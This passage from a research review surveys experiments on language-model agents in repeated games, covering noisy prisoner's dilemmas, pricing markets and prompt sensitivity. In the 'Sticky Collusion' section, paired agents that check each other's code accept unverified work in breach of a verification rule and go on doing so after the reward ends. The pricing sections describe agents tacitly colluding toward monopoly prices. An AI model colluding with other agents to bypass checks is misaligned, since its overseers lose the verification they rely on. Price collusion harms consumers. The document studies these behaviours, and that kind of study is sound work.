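In the prisoner's dilemma, models react to defection more reliably. When partners changed every round in *CoopEval*, the models defected 80 to 100% of the time against an agent that had defected in the previous round. Anwar and Georgalos find that tit-for-tat best describes GPT-5.2's play. This is consistent with how GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in Tran and Yu's market. GPT-5.2 also punished defection for longer than people did.

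### When moves go wrong

The people who played GPT-5.2 saw every move correctly. If two tit-for-tat agents with the same payoffs sometimes mistook cooperation for defection and defection for cooperation, their long-run average payoff would be 21, compared with 30 for steady cooperation and 17 for steady defection. Longer punishments could lower the average further. Whether language models adjust to such errors therefore matters in practice.

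*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, January 2025) provides early evidence from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into Python programs. The prompts asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, and each model wrote 25 of each kind for each of three prompt styles. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite move.

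The next table gives the average payoff per round when cooperative strategies played each other. In the "refined" style, the model criticised and rewrote its first attempt. In the "story" style, the model first planned for a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation.

| Model and prompt style | No errors | 10% action errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refined | 2.99 | 2.61 |
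| ChatGPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

For comparison, two agents that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 at this error rate. Two copies of generous tit-for-tat that forgive a third of defections would average 2.74, two copies of win-stay lose-shift 2.60, and two copies of plain tit-for-tat 2.25. ChatGPT-4o's strategies therefore recovered from errors about as well as the forgiving rules. Claude's did worse than plain tit-for-tat in two of the three styles. In one of those two, they cooperated almost perfectly when there were no errors, so a test without noise would have missed the weakness.

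Errors also helped aggressive strategies spread. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players, four of each kind, in which successful players gradually replaced the others. If no kind had an advantage, each would take over in a third of the simulations. With Claude's refined strategies, the aggressive players took over in 16% of simulations without errors and 37% with them. With ChatGPT-4o's refined strategies, the share rose from 19% to 28%. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive players because their partners can't tell whether a defection was deliberate.

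An agent that chooses its moves one at a time may have more trouble forgiving at random than a program does. Generous tit-for-tat depends on random forgiveness, and *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) finds that no tested model reliably follows prescribed probabilities without a randomisation tool. In the game tested, asymmetric matching pennies, a player's equilibrium probabilities depend on its opponent's payoffs, but the models, like people, responded to their own. This behaviour would also undermine belief-free equilibria. A developer can avoid part of the problem by giving the agent a random number generator, but the agent still needs to calculate the right probability.

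For comparison, people can be very forgiving when signals are noisy. Anwar and Georgalos took their payoffs and continuation probability from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which people played each other and saw signals of past moves that were right 90% of the time. When they could talk before every round, between 94% and 100% used lenient, forgiving strategies, depending on how the experiment shared the signals. Talking probably accounts for some of this, since players could explain a bad signal or renew an agreement. The experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, described earlier, is consistent with this.

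### Noisy and hidden information

Willis and colleagues' tournaments included only action errors. A direct test of imperfect monitoring would vary how often agents misread each other's moves and keep everything else the same. Such experiments with language models seem rare, and the closest evidence comes from markets in which agents lack reliable information about their rivals.

One of Tran and Yu's experiments resembles Green and Porter's cartel. Two traders know what an asset is worth and can raise their joint profit by both holding back their orders. Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B to hold back and to punish a rival that traded too much. When the traders could see each other's orders, the punisher's response to a forced deviation was 0.34 (margin of error 0.16). When it could see only the total of all orders, including random ones from other traders, its response was 0.06 (margin of error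 0.08), and deviating was profitable. Evidently, telling a model to punish is not enough if it can't distinguish a deviation from noise. Tran and Yu classify this result as a case of false alarms.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, hid the rival's prices from agents entirely. Their standard agent sets a price each period after reading a history of earlier periods that includes the rival's prices. When two such agents sold differentiated products, prices stayed near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the agents' score on an index that runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price.

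This looks like Stigler's problem of secret price cuts, but replacing the detailed history with a summary also halved the index. Bichler and colleagues found that agents with detailed histories and visible prices discussed the rival in nearly all their notes, compared with 3 to 6% of notes when they had summaries and hidden prices. Prices may have fallen because the agents stopped considering their rival, rather than because they expected it to cheat. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

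Hiding prices didn't always restore competition. Two Gemini 3 Flash agents, one standard and one that worked from summaries, competed in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, with one run per condition. When both could see the other's price, the average market price over the last 100 periods was 0.356, close to the ceiling of 0.36. The summary-based agent undercut the standard agent in a third of those periods and earned 66% of the profit, while the standard agent stayed at the ceiling and never retaliated. When the summary-based agent couldn't see its rival's price, the average fell to 0.26, still well above the competitive range, because the agent could learn from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

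### Cooperation that outlasts its incentive

In a folk theorem, agents cooperate because they gain from it, so they should stop when they no longer gain. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* with pairs of agents that check each other's programming work. A rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of what the partner did. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can send each other only short messages, so they can never meet this condition. Each correct verdict earns 10 points, and since the work is usually sound, the agents gain by accepting it without the complete log.

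Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models, each at the point when a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice, then restarted the same histories under different conditions. The next table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
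| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most pairs continued after the reward ended, but stopped when they lost their memory. The penalty is less informative than it looks because, at 10 points for each unverified acceptance, it only cancelled the reward for accepting sound work, so agents had little to gain by changing their behaviour.

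The arrangement also differs from a prisoner's dilemma because accepting sound work benefits an agent whatever its partner does, so the pair needs no threat to sustain it. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer and stopped the reward, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, although the newcomer never did. Q-learners' high prices, by contrast, mostly collapse when they meet a new partner. The remaining agent had apparently learned to accept summaries in general, whether or not its partner did the same.

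Making the rule possible to follow was more effective. Once the agents could exchange complete logs, those that had been accepting unverified work read the logs and, in all but 2 of 135 cases, rejected the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

### Sensitivity to the model, the prompt and the memory format

There is good evidence that such experiments measure the prompt more than the agent. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Mistral Large defected more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs were larger, and that GPT-4o and Mistral agents with cooperative personalities strongly favoured defection when the prompt was in Vietnamese. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, quoting all prices in a currency unit ten times larger changed the price index of six of seven open-weight agents. When they added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, most of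 the models they had trained opened at that price.

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged. Agents that play differently when the currency unit changes are therefore not playing an equilibrium strategy, whether competitive or collusive. This is evidence against the threat of punishment as the explanation for their high prices.

Changes to memory affect some models much more than others. In Cahyono's experiment, deleting the record of past messages ended mutual acceptance for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% of episodes for Gemini, and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. In *CoopEval*, showing models the last two, three or four rounds made little difference to repeated play. Bichler and colleagues found that summarising a detailed history lowered prices but shortening it didn't, so the form of the record may matter more than its length.

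The choice of model matters at least as much. With the same game and prompt, Affonso's 25 models cooperated between 1.5% and 71.5% of the time. Cooperation rose over successive Google models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso also reports a fall at OpenAI, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but this comparison mixes model generations with model sizes, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. An operator who replaces an agent's model should test the agent's strategy again.

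The objection applies most strongly to claims about how much language models cooperate in general, and less to comparisons in which only one thing changes. Tran and Yu draw conclusions only from differences that hold within a single prompt, and Cahyono compares each saved history with itself. These designs can show that a forced price cut or a loss of memory changed an agent's behaviour, but the result may not carry over to another prompt. For example, Tran and Yu observed GPT-5.2 punishing price cuts only in a set-up where the model kept notes in memory files, and they can't say whether the model or the files produced the punishment.
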